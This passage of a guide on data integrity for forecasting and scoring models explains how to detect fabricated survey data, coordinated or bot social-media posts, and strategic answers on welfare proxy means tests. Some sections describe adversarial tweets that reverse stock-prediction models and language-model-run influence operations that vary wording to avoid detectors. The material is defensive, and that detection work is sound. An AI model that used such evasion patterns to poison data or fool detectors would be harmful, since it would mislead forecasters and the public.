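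Steady results can also have honest explanations. Pollsters who weight their samples by how people voted in the last election get steadier results, and a rolling average that reuses last week's interviews changes slowly. The test therefore works best on unweighted figures from separate samples.

Unusual patterns in the digits are harder to explain away. Morris (2026) recalls that a firm called Research 2000 faked a daily tracker of Barack Obama's approval rating for the website Daily Kos for over a year. Grebner, Weissman and Weissman (2010) noticed in *Research 2000: Problems in Plain Sight* that the firm's percentages for men and women were nearly always both odd or both even, which would happen only about half the time in real data. Romenesko reported in *Daily Kos accuses Research 2000 of fabricating or manipulating poll data* that the firm's president insisted he had conducted every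 poll properly.

### Interviewers who invent their share

An honest supplier may still employ dishonest interviewers. An interviewer paid a fixed amount per interview can save a day's travel by filling in the forms at home. The Bangladeshi survey used to build the poverty scorecard was long enough to tempt a tired interviewer to invent answers, though there is no sign that any did. A model trained on invented households would reproduce interviewers' beliefs about the poor, for instance that poor households never own a fan.

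Timing logs reveal careless fabrication. An interviewer's interviews can't all be real if they overlap, or if there are a dozen 45-minute interviews in one day with no time to travel between them. Location records and short audio recordings make fabrication even harder, if respondents agree to them.

Call-backs check whether the interviews took place. A supervisor contacts some of the respondents again, asks whether anyone interviewed them and for how long, and rechecks a few facts that shouldn't have changed. If an interviewer invented 10 of her 50 interviews, calling 5 respondents at random has a 69% chance of including at least one invented interview, and calling 10 has a 92% chance. These figures assume that everyone can be reached and that the caller is honest, so somebody outside the interviewing team should make the calls. One wrong phone number is weak evidence of fabrication, but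 an interviewer with many more wrong numbers than her colleagues should be checked further.

### Near-duplicate respondents

Inventing a whole questionnaire is tedious, so someone falsifying data may copy a real one and change a few answers. To detect this, Kuriakose and Robbins (2016), in *Don't Get Duped*, proposed comparing each respondent with all the others and recording the highest percentage of questions on which the answers are identical. They regard substantial falsification as likely if more than 5% of respondents match someone else on over 85% of questions. This test flagged about 17% of 1,008 national surveys from around the world.

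Whether an 85% match is suspicious depends on how often honest people would match that closely by chance. A survey of 1,000 people contains 499,500 possible pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs would match on at least 85% of the questions if everybody answered honestly and answers to different questions were unrelated.

| Questions | Chance that two people agree on a question | Chance that a pair matches on at least 85% | Expected matching pairs |
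|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 6 in a billion | 0.003 |
| 20 | 40% | 5 in 100,000 | 24 |
| 40 | 70% | 2.4% | About 11,900 |

Two people agree about 40% of the time on a question with three options chosen by 50%, 35% and 15% of respondents. With 40 such questions, even one matching pair of respondents would be alarming. If 82% of people give the same answer to a yes/no question, two people agree on it about 70% of the time. With 40 questions like that, each honest respondent would match about 24 others, and the test would flag nearly every respondent.

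Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at Pew made this objection the same year in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016). They argued that no single threshold suits every survey, because high matches also depend on the number of questions, the number of answer options, the sample size and how alike the respondents are. They found that honest surveys could exceed the threshold. Real answers are also correlated, since someone who trusts one government office tends to trust others, and this produces more matches than the table allows for.

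The objection is a good reason to drop the fixed threshold, but analysts can still compare records. Exact copies across a long questionnaire with varied answers are still hard to explain. For less obvious cases, an analyst can compare pairs of records from the same interviewer with pairs from different interviewers in the same district. If 8% of one interviewer's pairs match closely and 1% of her colleagues' do, similarity among local people is unlikely to be the reason. But the test can't find fabricated records that were each generated separately, and software can now produce thousands of those.

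### What to put in the contract

Paying for a survey doesn't by itself give the client the means to check it. Spagat, in *RHUL PIR Presentation*, recounts asking for the data behind a series of polls that ABC News and the BBC had sponsored, and learning that the BBC had never had them. The contract should therefore give the buyer the evidence needed for these checks. If a supplier refuses, the buyer learns of the problem before the data reach a model.

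The contract should require the unedited file for every respondent, including those the supplier removed, with original IDs, start and finish times, and interviewer codes. The file should come straight from the platform that ran the survey, because Wedgewood handed over a raw file and the next person who fabricates data will know which columns to imitate. If the supplier uses subcontractors, it should name them and let the buyer contact them. For face-to-face work, the buyer needs the right to commission independent call-backs, so the supplier must ask respondents for permission during the interview.

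The supplier should also name the people responsible and meet the buyer by video or in person. FiftyPlusOne said it would start doing this with pollsters. The buyer should find contact details for the named people independently, for instance through a previous employer's switchboard, because an impostor can supply both a name and a reference to vouch for it.

Some checks take time, so the buyer should withhold part of the payment until they are complete. The contract should require the supplier to keep the original records for as long as the model is in use, to report any fraud it later discovers, and to repeat the survey or refund the money. YouGov offered to run its churchgoing survey again, but a smaller supplier might disappear. A buyer who keeps a copy of the raw file, with each record's supplier and interviewer marked, can still remove the suspect records and retrain the model.

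## Filtering social-media posts before they feed a forecast

Someone who builds a forecast from public posts has to decide which posts to leave out by examining the posts and the behavior of the accounts behind them. Unlike a survey designer, she can't add trap questions or hold a supplier to a contract.

### How posts become predictors

A forecasting model takes numbers as input, so a program first turns each day's posts into counts, sentiment scores, topic shares or locations. Coordinated posting distorts each of these differently.

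Post counts are the simplest input, and the Cincinnati clinic study used them. A group can inflate a count just by posting. Counting each account at most once a day limits the effect of one account posting repeatedly, but fifty accounts acting together still add fifty to the day's count. Counts also change without any falsification. Zhao notes that the share of Americans using social media rose from 21% in 2008 to 72% in 2018, so posts about flu would have increased even if flu cases had not.

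To measure sentiment, a program rates each post as favourable or hostile and averages the ratings. A campaign can shift this average without taking a side. If 90% of genuine posts about a vaccine are favourable, and a group adds posts that make up a tenth of the total, half for the vaccine and half against, the favourable share falls to 86%, which looks to a health department like declining confidence.

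Topic models group words that tend to occur together and estimate each group's share of the discussion. *Topics of Nicotine-Related Discussions on Twitter* compares 300,360 posts from accounts classed as human with 21,180 from automated accounts (bots). Quitting nicotine came up in 10.2% of the human posts. Bots wrote only 6.6% of the combined posts, but depending on their content, the combined share for quitting could have been anywhere from 9.6% to 16.1%. The claim that nicotine is safe appeared in 0.5% of human posts, and bots could have raised that to 7%, much as false answers can inflate estimates of rare behaviours in surveys.

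Location is the weakest of these predictors because few posts include it. In *E-Cigarette Surveillance With Social Media Data*, Allem, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) mapped discussion of e-cigarettes but could locate only about 1% of users, partly from what people had typed in their profiles. Their map used 26,565 posts from four months, or between four and five a day for the average US state. Anyone can type a state's name into a profile, so five false posts a day could double the apparent interest in an average state.

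### What the health studies measured

The best-known evidence on false accounts in health discussions is several years old. It shows that the accounts were present, and sometimes what they posted about, but it does not measure how much worse they made a forecast.

Allem and colleagues collected 6,185,153 posts between December 2016 and April 2017. They used a list of keywords to remove 65% as spam, then separated bots from people with a program called BotOrNot. The odds that a hashtag was #quitsmoking were 2.3 times as high for bots as for people. They were 2.9 times as high for #ismog, a new device, and about a fifth as high for #vapecommunity. A model that used these posts to estimate how many smokers were switching to e-cigarettes to quit would have been trained partly on advertising. The study had no sales figures or quit rates to compare with the posts, so it doesn't show how large the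 error would be.

Gizmodo reported that David Broniatowski's team was looking at social media as a faster and cheaper way to follow opinion than surveys, and found far more hostility to vaccines on Twitter than the surveys had. The team then studied 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017, according to *Weaponized Health Communication*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the team's 2018 article. Russian trolls (people posing as someone else to stir up conflict) and several kinds of bot posted about vaccines more often than average users did. Under one hashtag that the trolls had promoted, 43% of posts favoured vaccination, 38% opposed it and 19% were neutral.

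Accounts that spread malware and unwanted advertising shared 75% more anti-vaccine messages than average users, according to George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018), probably as bait for clicks. According to KQED's *America's Vaccine Wars Stoked by Russian Bots and Troll Armies*, Broniatowski told the health news outlet STAT that even an equal split between pro- and anti-vaccine messages misrepresents opinion, because a large majority of Americans support vaccination.

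False accounts may explain only some of the mismatch. People who oppose vaccines may post about them more, which would make Twitter unrepresentative even if every post were sincere. Broniatowski also said nobody could know exactly how many of the tweets came from bots and trolls. Without that number, or a forecast to test, the study can't show how much those tweets would have changed a prediction.

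A later study, described in University of Sydney's *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine information not as big* (2020), followed more than 53,000 active US users and over 20 million vaccine-related tweets from 2017 to 2019. Only a small fraction of what reached these users came from bots. This is reassuring about bots' effect on public opinion, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because her program collects every matching post, including those that nobody reads.

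### Predictions that went wrong

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage that fake tweets did to stock predictions. The researchers tested three models that use recent tweets and past prices to predict whether a share price will rise or fall, with data on 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. For each prediction that a model had got right, they added a copy of one genuine tweet with a single word changed.

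The better of their two methods reversed between 16% and 20% of these predictions, depending on the model, while random changes reversed between 5% and 12%. In a simulation of about two years of trading, an investor who began with $10,000 and followed one of the models ended up about $3,200 poorer because of the added tweets. The researchers used their access to the models' inner workings to choose each change, and they left attackers without that access to later work. The best models of this kind were right only about 60% of the time, so their predictions may have been unusually easy to reverse. The false tweets were given to models that had already been trained, so the experiment doesn't show what false posts in the training data would do.

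Google Flu Trends overestimated the 2013 flu peak by 140%, with no known attacker involved. Healthy people who search for flu after seeing it on the news would produce such an error, and a filter for false accounts would not remove their searches. A forecaster whose model has started to overpredict should therefore check for news coverage and platform changes as well as bots.

Detection methods from 2025 and 2026 are much better at finding accounts that act together. Researchers still judge these methods by whether they find the right accounts, so these studies don't show whether removing those accounts improves a forecast.

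### Why scoring accounts one at a time misleads

The health studies relied on programs that score each account individually. Suppose a forecaster has 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are automated. Her detector flags 80% of the automated accounts (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the human ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Human | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
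| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Seven in ten flagged accounts belong to people, and even a more accurate detector can flag as many people as bots. Allem and colleagues cite an accuracy above 95% for their method and infer that it wrongly removes few genuine accounts. But if it correctly classified 95% of bots and 95% of people, and 5% of 10,000 accounts were bots, it would flag 475 bots and 475 people.

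The same errors inflate estimates of how common bots are. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* reports that bots made up 14.31% of users in a Spanish-language network that supported vaccination and 16.19% in one that opposed it. The correction used earlier for AI respondents, with the error rates in the table, would reduce these figures to about 6% and 9%.

Removing the flagged accounts can still improve a count if bots post a lot. If each person in the example posts once a day and each bot 20 times, bots write 51% of the posts before filtering and 19% afterwards. Filtering also removes a tenth of the genuine posts. That matters little if the detector's errors are random, but it may well misclassify people who post constantly as bots, and people who are ill at home might post that often.

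Automation is also a poor sign of falsehood, since a hospital may run a bot that posts accurate waiting times, and the Russian trolls were people. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers had no agreed definition of a malicious account, that human labellers often missed sophisticated ones, and that these accounts changed their behaviour to avoid detection. These problems led researchers to examine groups of accounts, which can be unusually similar even when each account seems normal.

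### Looking for accounts that act together

The analyst first records what each account shares, such as links, hashtags, reposts and wording, and when it shares them. She then gives common items less weight, because two people who share the day's biggest news story have little in common. She calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, connects the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and inspects the clusters that appear.

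Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use a standard formula for the weights. If *n* of *N* accounts shared an item, then

weight = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

The table applies it to four accounts out of 1,000.

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| National news story | 500 | 1.10 | A, C, D |
| Health department page | 200 | 1.79 | B, C, D |
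| Local clinic's opening hours | 10 | 4.62 | D |
| Obscure blog post | 4 | 5.53 | A, B |
| Obscure petition | 4 | 5.53 | A, B |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that share the same things in the same proportions. If no account shares the same link more than once, the analyst first adds up the squared weights of the links that both accounts shared. She then adds up the squared weights of all the links each account shared, multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. The cosine is the first sum divided by this square root.

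For A and B, the squared weights of the blog post and the petition add up to 61.1. The totals for their full lists are 62.3 and 64.3, and the square root of 62.3 × 64.3 is 63.3. Dividing 61.1 by 63.3 gives a similarity of 0.97. The similarity for C and D is 0.41.

If every link had the same weight, A and B would score 0.67, and C and D would score 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the analyst would have connected C and D, the two ordinary readers, and missed A and B, the suspicious pair. With the weights, she connects A and B and can check whether the other two accounts that shared the blog post and the petition belong with them.

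She then reads the posts. Four accounts deserve suspicion if they were all created on the same day and post about flu in a city they never otherwise mention. The calculation gives the same scores to four members of a village choir who share the choir's blog and its petition to save the hall, but they don't deserve suspicion.

### Setting the threshold

Researchers have not settled on a threshold for detecting coordination. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares several methods, including one that links posts whose wording has a similarity score of at least 0.7 and another that keeps only links more than one standard deviation above the average. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) keeps the strongest 1 in 100,000 links, which left 11 clusters containing 542 of 49,333 accounts. A rule that keeps a fixed share of links will always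 keep some, even when nobody coordinated.

For TikTok, *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) tries several thresholds and picks the one that gives the most coherent and interpretable clusters. It also warns that a short time window can catch only some members of a cluster. Comparing thresholds is sensible, but an analyst who expects to find a campaign may judge clusters that look like one to be the most coherent.

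Silva and colleagues show why any fixed similarity threshold misleads. Accounts that use many hashtags overlap by chance, so the researchers calculated how similar two accounts would be if they chose hashtags at random. They shuffled which accounts had used which hashtags but kept each account's level of activity and each hashtag's popularity. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 among accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 among accounts with 500 each.

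In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. A fixed threshold would treat the pairs alike, even though chance would produce a match that close less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

The researchers then combined evidence from reposts, hashtags and links to rank accounts in nine datasets of operations that platforms had identified. The best version ranked an account from an operation above an ordinary one 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The ranking was nearly perfect for operations from Venezuela and Cuba, but worse than chance for one from Iran.

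Those figures cover only accounts with enough activity to compare, which excludes about half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts. About half of the remaining accounts belonged to an operation. That share would probably be much smaller in a forecaster's own data, so more of the accounts near the top of her list would be genuine.

A tightly connected group of accounts is weak evidence of a coordinated operation by itself. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 known operations and found such groups in nearly all of the data, whether or not the groups were the operation. When they combined seven kinds of activity, such as replies and reposts, the typical group their method picked out consisted mostly of ordinary users. Only 4% to 22% of its accounts belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance.

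They also derived how strong a signal must be for a practical method to detect it. By their formulas, a group of 50 among 10,000 accounts needs a signal per pair nearly six times as strong as a group of 200 does. Small groups can therefore go undetected, and they can still be large enough to distort a local forecast that, like Cincinnati's, relies on a few posts a day.

Some false posts involve no group, so a search for coordination would miss them. Xie and colleagues recall that in 2013 a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the stock market briefly lost $136 billion in value.

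### Genuine campaigns and real outbreaks

Coordinated posts can be honest. A patients' group might ask its members to describe their symptoms on the same day with the same hashtag. Their posts would be true but would still push up that day's count of symptoms. The forecaster can leave the posts out of the count without treating the members as frauds. Mass comments to government offices can present the same problem.

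Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users is the best protection against mistaking shared interests for coordination. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which apparent cooperation between different states' operations no longer had statistical support once ordinary accounts were included.

Filtering posts for a health forecast is hardest during an outbreak. When a school closes because of flu, hundreds of parents may share the same notice within an hour and describe the same symptoms. Their accounts will look coordinated, so an automatic filter could delete their posts just when a clinic needs them.

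One remedy Iannucci and colleagues tested was to compare each account's timing with that of everyone else who shared the same item, so that people who all react to a popular post no longer stand out. But this method found no signal from the known operation in half of the cases they examined, partly because their data included only a sample of ordinary users and many items had just two sharers.

A forecaster can test her filter on past outbreaks that clinic records confirm. If the filter would have removed 5% of posts in ordinary weeks but 40% at the height of an epidemic, she shouldn't let it delete any posts until a person has reviewed them.

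### Accounts run by language models

Searching for copied text used to expose many campaigns, but it will miss more of them now that a language model can write the same message in a hundred different ways. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussion on the messaging service Telegram, tests detectors against operations run by language models. Its simplest detector looks for identical text from two channels within an hour. Another looks for nearly the same words within six hours, and a third looks for nearly the same meaning, so it can match an English post with its Russian translation.

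In illness forecasting, a detector that searches for posts with similar meanings can mistake genuine posts for a coordinated campaign. People with flu tend to say the same few things, so it could easily match two strangers who both write that they were up all night with a fever and a cough. Such a detector needs a baseline of ordinary flu posts from a season when nobody suspected a campaign.

Timing and links may be more reliable signals than wording. *TeleTwin* also includes detectors for channels that post the same link within an hour, and for channels that post in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict. An operator who wants to promote a website still has to link to it, even if the text varies from post to post. But someone who only wants to inflate a count of symptoms needs no link and can set the software to post at irregular times.

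### What a forecaster can still see

All of these methods require a record of which account posted what, and many forecasting pipelines discard it. The Cincinnati team dropped reposts, links and user names, which made sense for counting sick people but removed most of the traces of coordination. A forecaster can leave reposts and links out of the count but keep them in a separate copy for screening, with a random code in place of each username.

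Access to platform data has also shrunk. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Silva and colleagues write that data on past and current operations is extremely hard to get because most platforms lack transparency. Researchers therefore test their detection methods on operations platforms chose to disclose. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that platforms mostly catch the accounts that are easiest to catch, which would make the methods look better than they are.

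A partial feed can be good enough to forecast from even if it is useless for detecting coordinated accounts. The vaccine researchers drew on a random 1% of all tweets, according to Gizmodo. A forecaster can get a fair estimate of a large count by multiplying the number in such a sample by 100. But if two accounts each post the same 20 links, the chance that the sample includes both accounts' posts of a given link is 1 in 10,000, so the pair would almost certainly appear to have nothing in common. Before relying on a feed, a forecaster should check whether it includes every post from the accounts it covers, because finding no clusters in a partial feed is very weak evidence that the accounts aren't coordinated.

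### Forecasting with and without the suspect posts

As with suspicious survey answers, the forecaster should mark suspect posts and check whether they change the decision before deleting any. The simplified clinic model from earlier predicts 60 visits plus 2 for every flu post. Tonight 18 of the 30 posts come from a suspect cluster, so the forecast is 120 visits with the cluster and 84 without it. If the clinic calls in an extra nurse when the forecast reaches 100, the decision depends on those 18 posts, and somebody should read them. If only 3 of the posts were suspect, the forecast without them would be 114, and the clinic would call the nurse either way.

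Filtering tonight's posts but not the training data can introduce a new error. Suppose the filter also removes a tenth of genuine posts every night. A model trained on unfiltered counts would then receive 27 posts instead of 30 and predict 114 visits instead of 120. A fair test compares a model trained and run on all posts with one trained and run on filtered posts.

She can run both versions on past seasons and check their forecasts against the clinic's visit records. She needs to decide in advance what counts as a correct forecast. That decision is easy for daily visits but harder for events such as protests, where a prediction may get the city right and the day wrong. Zhao describes two common rules. One compares each prediction with what happened at that exact place and time. The other pairs predictions with events so that the overall mismatch is as small as possible. The second rule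 is less strict, so a version tested under it could look better than one tested under the first without being more accurate.

To interpret the difference, the forecaster does a third run, removing a set of accounts that nobody suspects, with the same number of posts on the same days as the suspect cluster, and repeats this with many such sets. If the forecast moves just as far each time, the model is sensitive to losing posts, and the result doesn't show whether the cluster is false. If removing the cluster lowers the forecast for one district by 30 visits and removing the other sets lowers it by about 5, the cluster raises that forecast more than ordinary accounts do.

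Even then, the posts might come from a neighbourhood where many people really are ill. Someone could find out the same evening by calling a local doctor or pharmacy. If nobody can check in time, the clinic can plan for the range between the two forecasts, for instance by asking a nurse to stay on call.

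## Scoring people who know what the score decides

People who apply for a welfare benefit know that the office will judge them by their answers, and they can often guess which answers would help. Someone who posts about flu, by contrast, rarely knows that a clinic's forecast depends on the post.

### Why people falsify answers in a proxy means test

The welfare office from earlier uses a proxy means test, which predicts a household's income from its answers about things like walls and fans. According to *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020), governments send interviewers from door to door every few years to record who lives in each household, what it owns and what the home is made of. Indonesia's test covers 34 types of housing features and assets.

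A household that owns something on the list can get a higher prediction and lose its benefit. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that the Indonesian test works like a 15% tax on extra consumption for a household that fully understands it. They also mention stories of families hiding televisions and motorcycles under a tarpaulin when interviewers approach. An interviewer can also leave a neighbour's fridge off the form, and an official can change the form later.

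### How far a household will shade its answers

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes strategic answering as a game. An organisation publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person may then change their features. They do so only if acceptance is worth more to them than the least money or effort needed to secure it. In one example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well, so it starts to count books in admissions. Parents can then acquire books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances of admission.

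*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* works out what happens when the benefit rises steadily with the score. Suppose the score measures need, and each unit of an answer adds *b* points, each worth one unit of money. Changing the answer by *d* units costs the household *cd*²/2, so shading it slightly is cheap and a big change is expensive. The household's net gain is

*bd* − *cd*²/2

One more unit of change brings in *b* and costs about *cd*. The household stops when the two are equal, at *d* = *b*/*c*. This change raises the score by *b* × *b*/*c*, or *b*²/*c*, and the total rise is the sum of these amounts over all the answers.

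Suppose two answers have costs of 1 and 8. With weights of 4 and 2, the household shifts the first answer by 4 and the second by 0.25, which raises its score by 16 + 0.5 = 16.5 points. With weights of 1 and 4, it shifts them by 1 and 0.5, which raises its score by only 1 + 2 = 3 points.

The second rule is harder to exploit but may be less accurate. Suppose the first rule measures need perfectly when everyone answers honestly, the two answers are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of three rules in two cases. In the first, everyone is honest. In the second, a random half of applicants slightly exaggerate or understate their answers to raise their scores, and the office subtracts the average rise from every score.

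| Weights | Rise for a strategic household | Typical error, everyone honest | Typical error, half strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 16.5 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.6 and 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

True need has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points here. When half the applicants are strategic, the first rule does worse than giving everybody the same score. The second rule does better than the first once about one applicant in twenty is strategic. But the second rule also gives the harder-to-change answer twice as much weight as it should, so the third rule is better on both counts. An office that only shifts weight towards hard-to-fake questions could lose more accuracy than necessary.

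Many benefits have a cut-off instead of rising steadily with the score. Raising a score by *S* points to cross it costs a household at least *S*² divided by twice the same sum. If the benefit is worth 10, cheating would be worthwhile for households up to about 18 points short under the first rule and up to about 8 points short under the second. They would stop as soon as they had crossed, so their scores would cluster just past the cut-off.

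Retraining on the changed answers may not solve the problem. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* simulates a standard model whose average squared error rises from 0.27 to nearly 4,000 once people respond to it. Retraining on all the data so far took more than a thousand rounds to come close to a model that had allowed for the response from the start. Retraining on only the latest round never settled. The simulation was designed to show how badly standard methods can fail, so it doesn't show how often they do.

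### Colombia: officials who had the formula

Colombia's poverty index ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100, and city families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover examined records for about 18 million people whom municipalities had interviewed between 1994 and 2003. A break in the distribution of scores at the cut-off first appeared in 1998, after the formula was released to local officials, and then grew. The researchers found no break when they applied the same formula to household surveys in which no benefit was at stake, so a recession or a real change in poverty is an unlikely cause.

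For most families, the recorded score matched the one calculated from their recorded answers, so whoever cheated mostly changed answers instead of overwriting the score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person, which individual applicants could hardly have arranged.

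Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people across the country with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of those in a national survey. Some of the matches may be innocent, since poor families on one street can have the same walls, water supply and schooling. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about 3 million people had altered scores, at a cost of some 7% of the health and social security budget.

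The model of strategic answering has to account separately for how hard it is for officials to falsify answers. To change the wall material on its record, a family has to rebuild its walls or deceive an interviewer who can see them. An official editing the record can change "brick" to "mud" as easily as any other answer. Questions that are hard for applicants to fake therefore offer little protection against falsification by officials.

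### Indonesia: false reports or fewer televisions?

If fewer households report owning a television after the government starts asking about televisions, they may be lying or they may have stopped buying them. Banerjee and colleagues tested which was happening with an experiment inside Indonesia's 2015 poverty census, which reached 25 million households. The form asked about flat-screen televisions in some randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. A second random split determined whether it asked about active SIM cards or toilets.

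About six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report one. Retailers' figures showed no matching fall in sales, and the researchers estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from underreporting. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect, so households don't appear to hide everything a form asks about.

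The households that hid televisions gained nothing by it, because the government had never put the new questions into its formula and didn't use the later survey to choose who got benefits. Some people evidently suspected that their answers would affect their benefits. This is a problem for model builders, who would normally look to a national survey of this kind for honest training data. If households in the training survey also hide televisions, the formula will underestimate how strongly owning one signals a higher income. The experiment doesn't show how many households lied in the census itself, where more was at stake.

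### Kenya: measuring the cost of manipulation

To use the *b*²/*c* formula, an office has to know the costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated them in Kenya in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a newer version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The earlier version reports that 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app offered random rewards for changing one habit, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, so the researchers could see how much behaviour changed for a given payment. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones.

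The researchers then built two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income from phone use. They fitted the standard kind only to ordinary behaviour, while the robust kind also took into account their estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change. For income, the robust rule put nearly three-quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the standard rule did, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app classified them as, for example, high earners, and some saw the exact rule.

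When participants behaved as usual, the typical error was $3.70 for the standard rules and $3.75 for the robust ones, so the robust rules were only slightly less accurate. When participants could see the rule, the errors rose to $4.93 and $4.31. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that disclosure worsened performance by 23% for the standard rules and by 9.3% for the robust ones. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

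The results support the method more than the practice of scoring people by their phone use. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payout of about $3. The participants also had to change their actual behavior, because the app recorded it, whereas a welfare applicant can give a false answer and mainly risks being found out.

Most welfare offices couldn't run such an experiment, but they could ask people who know the applicants. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and local research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. Their predictions made manipulation look easier than it was, but the costs of manipulation they implied had a 0.75 correlation with the measured costs. An office could use similar predictions to decide which questions to give less weight.

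### False answers and real changes

People can change an answer to raise their score and still be telling the truth. The parents with an attic full of books told the school nothing false, but their child is no better prepared. A pupil who studies for an entrance exam also raises her score on purpose, but she knows more afterwards. The Kenyan model leaves out behaviour like hers, which improves the outcome the score is meant to predict. An office that treated all strategic behaviour as cheating would discourage people from doing things that help them.

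People gain by looking poor on a poverty test, so the real changes they make in response are usually for the worse. Banerjee and colleagues recall that England and Scotland once taxed windows as a sign of wealth, and people boarded them up. A family that puts off buying a cow or a proper toilet to keep its benefit ends up worse off, but counting lies alone would miss this harm because every answer the family gives is true. The Indonesian results are reassuring about televisions and SIM cards, but neither matters to a family's health as much as a toilet does, and the researchers had no independent sales figures for toilets.

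### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Governments usually publish the questions and keep the formula secret. The Kenyan app experiment gives some support for this secrecy. When the app rewarded participants for acting like high earners but didn't show them the rule, they tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the standard rule rewarded. However, these averages were too imprecise to rely on.

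But secrecy may not last. Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule can leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but later research cited by Camacho and Conover found that individuals manipulated that version too. Secrecy also doesn't stop officials who already know the formula from exploiting it.

Secrecy can also hide a bad formula. Kenya's public health insurer asks households dozens of questions, predicts their income and charges them a percentage of the predicted amount. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) explains that the government had published the formula but withheld details of the questions and the training data. The insurer released them under pressure from the Ombudsman. Journalists then rebuilt the model and found that it systematically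 overcharged the poorest households and undercharged the richest. The model could make these errors even when applicants answered truthfully. One woman who had struggled to pay while pregnant appealed through an automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. A welfare office can provide much of this without publishing every weight in advance. It can show each household its recorded answers, name the ones that counted most against it and let the household correct mistakes. It can also give the full formula and training data to an independent reviewer. Applicants who compare their explanations may eventually work out the weights, so the office should choose a formula that would still work reasonably well if everyone knew it. The Kenyan experiment suggests that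 the loss of accuracy from using such a formula can be modest.

### What strategic applicants cost honest ones

If false answers raised every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Other applicants are harmed when some people inflate their scores more than others. Under the first rule in the table, a strategic household can overtake an honest one that is up to 16.5 points needier. Under the second rule, the limit is 3 points.

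An office that raises its cut-off to offset false answers can exclude honest households. If half of the households that apply inflate their scores by 16.5 points, the average rises by 8.25. Raising the cut-off by 8.25 points would keep out some of those households, but it would also exclude honest ones that had qualified by a smaller margin, even though their answers hadn't changed.

Manipulation often favors people with skills or connections. In the Kenyan experiment, someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, so by the formula that person's score also rises 2.5 times as much. In Colombia, knowing the right politician may have mattered more than any skill. Camacho and Conover allow that some altered scores may have helped needy families whom the index had wrongly excluded. Shading can even make a score more accurate if the neediest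 people find it easiest, but an office would need evidence of that before relying on it.

### Audits, records and better questions

Audits make lying riskier without penalizing people who answer truthfully. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a tool neglected in models of strategic answering. Suppose a lie is worth $100 in benefits and the office checks 5% of households. If the only penalty is losing the benefit, lying still pays. To remove the expected gain, the office would have to fine those it catches $1,900, which a poor family couldn't pay. If it checked half of the households, a $100 fine would be enough.

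Checking half of all households would be expensive, so the office might concentrate on those just inside the cut-off, where a small lie can change whether a household qualifies. It would still need some random checks, because the 45,000 identical Colombian records were 16 points inside the cut-off, and checks close to it would have missed them. The auditors should revisit homes and work independently of the municipality that did the interviews. They will also find honest mistakes, including some that cost families money, and should correct those without a fine.

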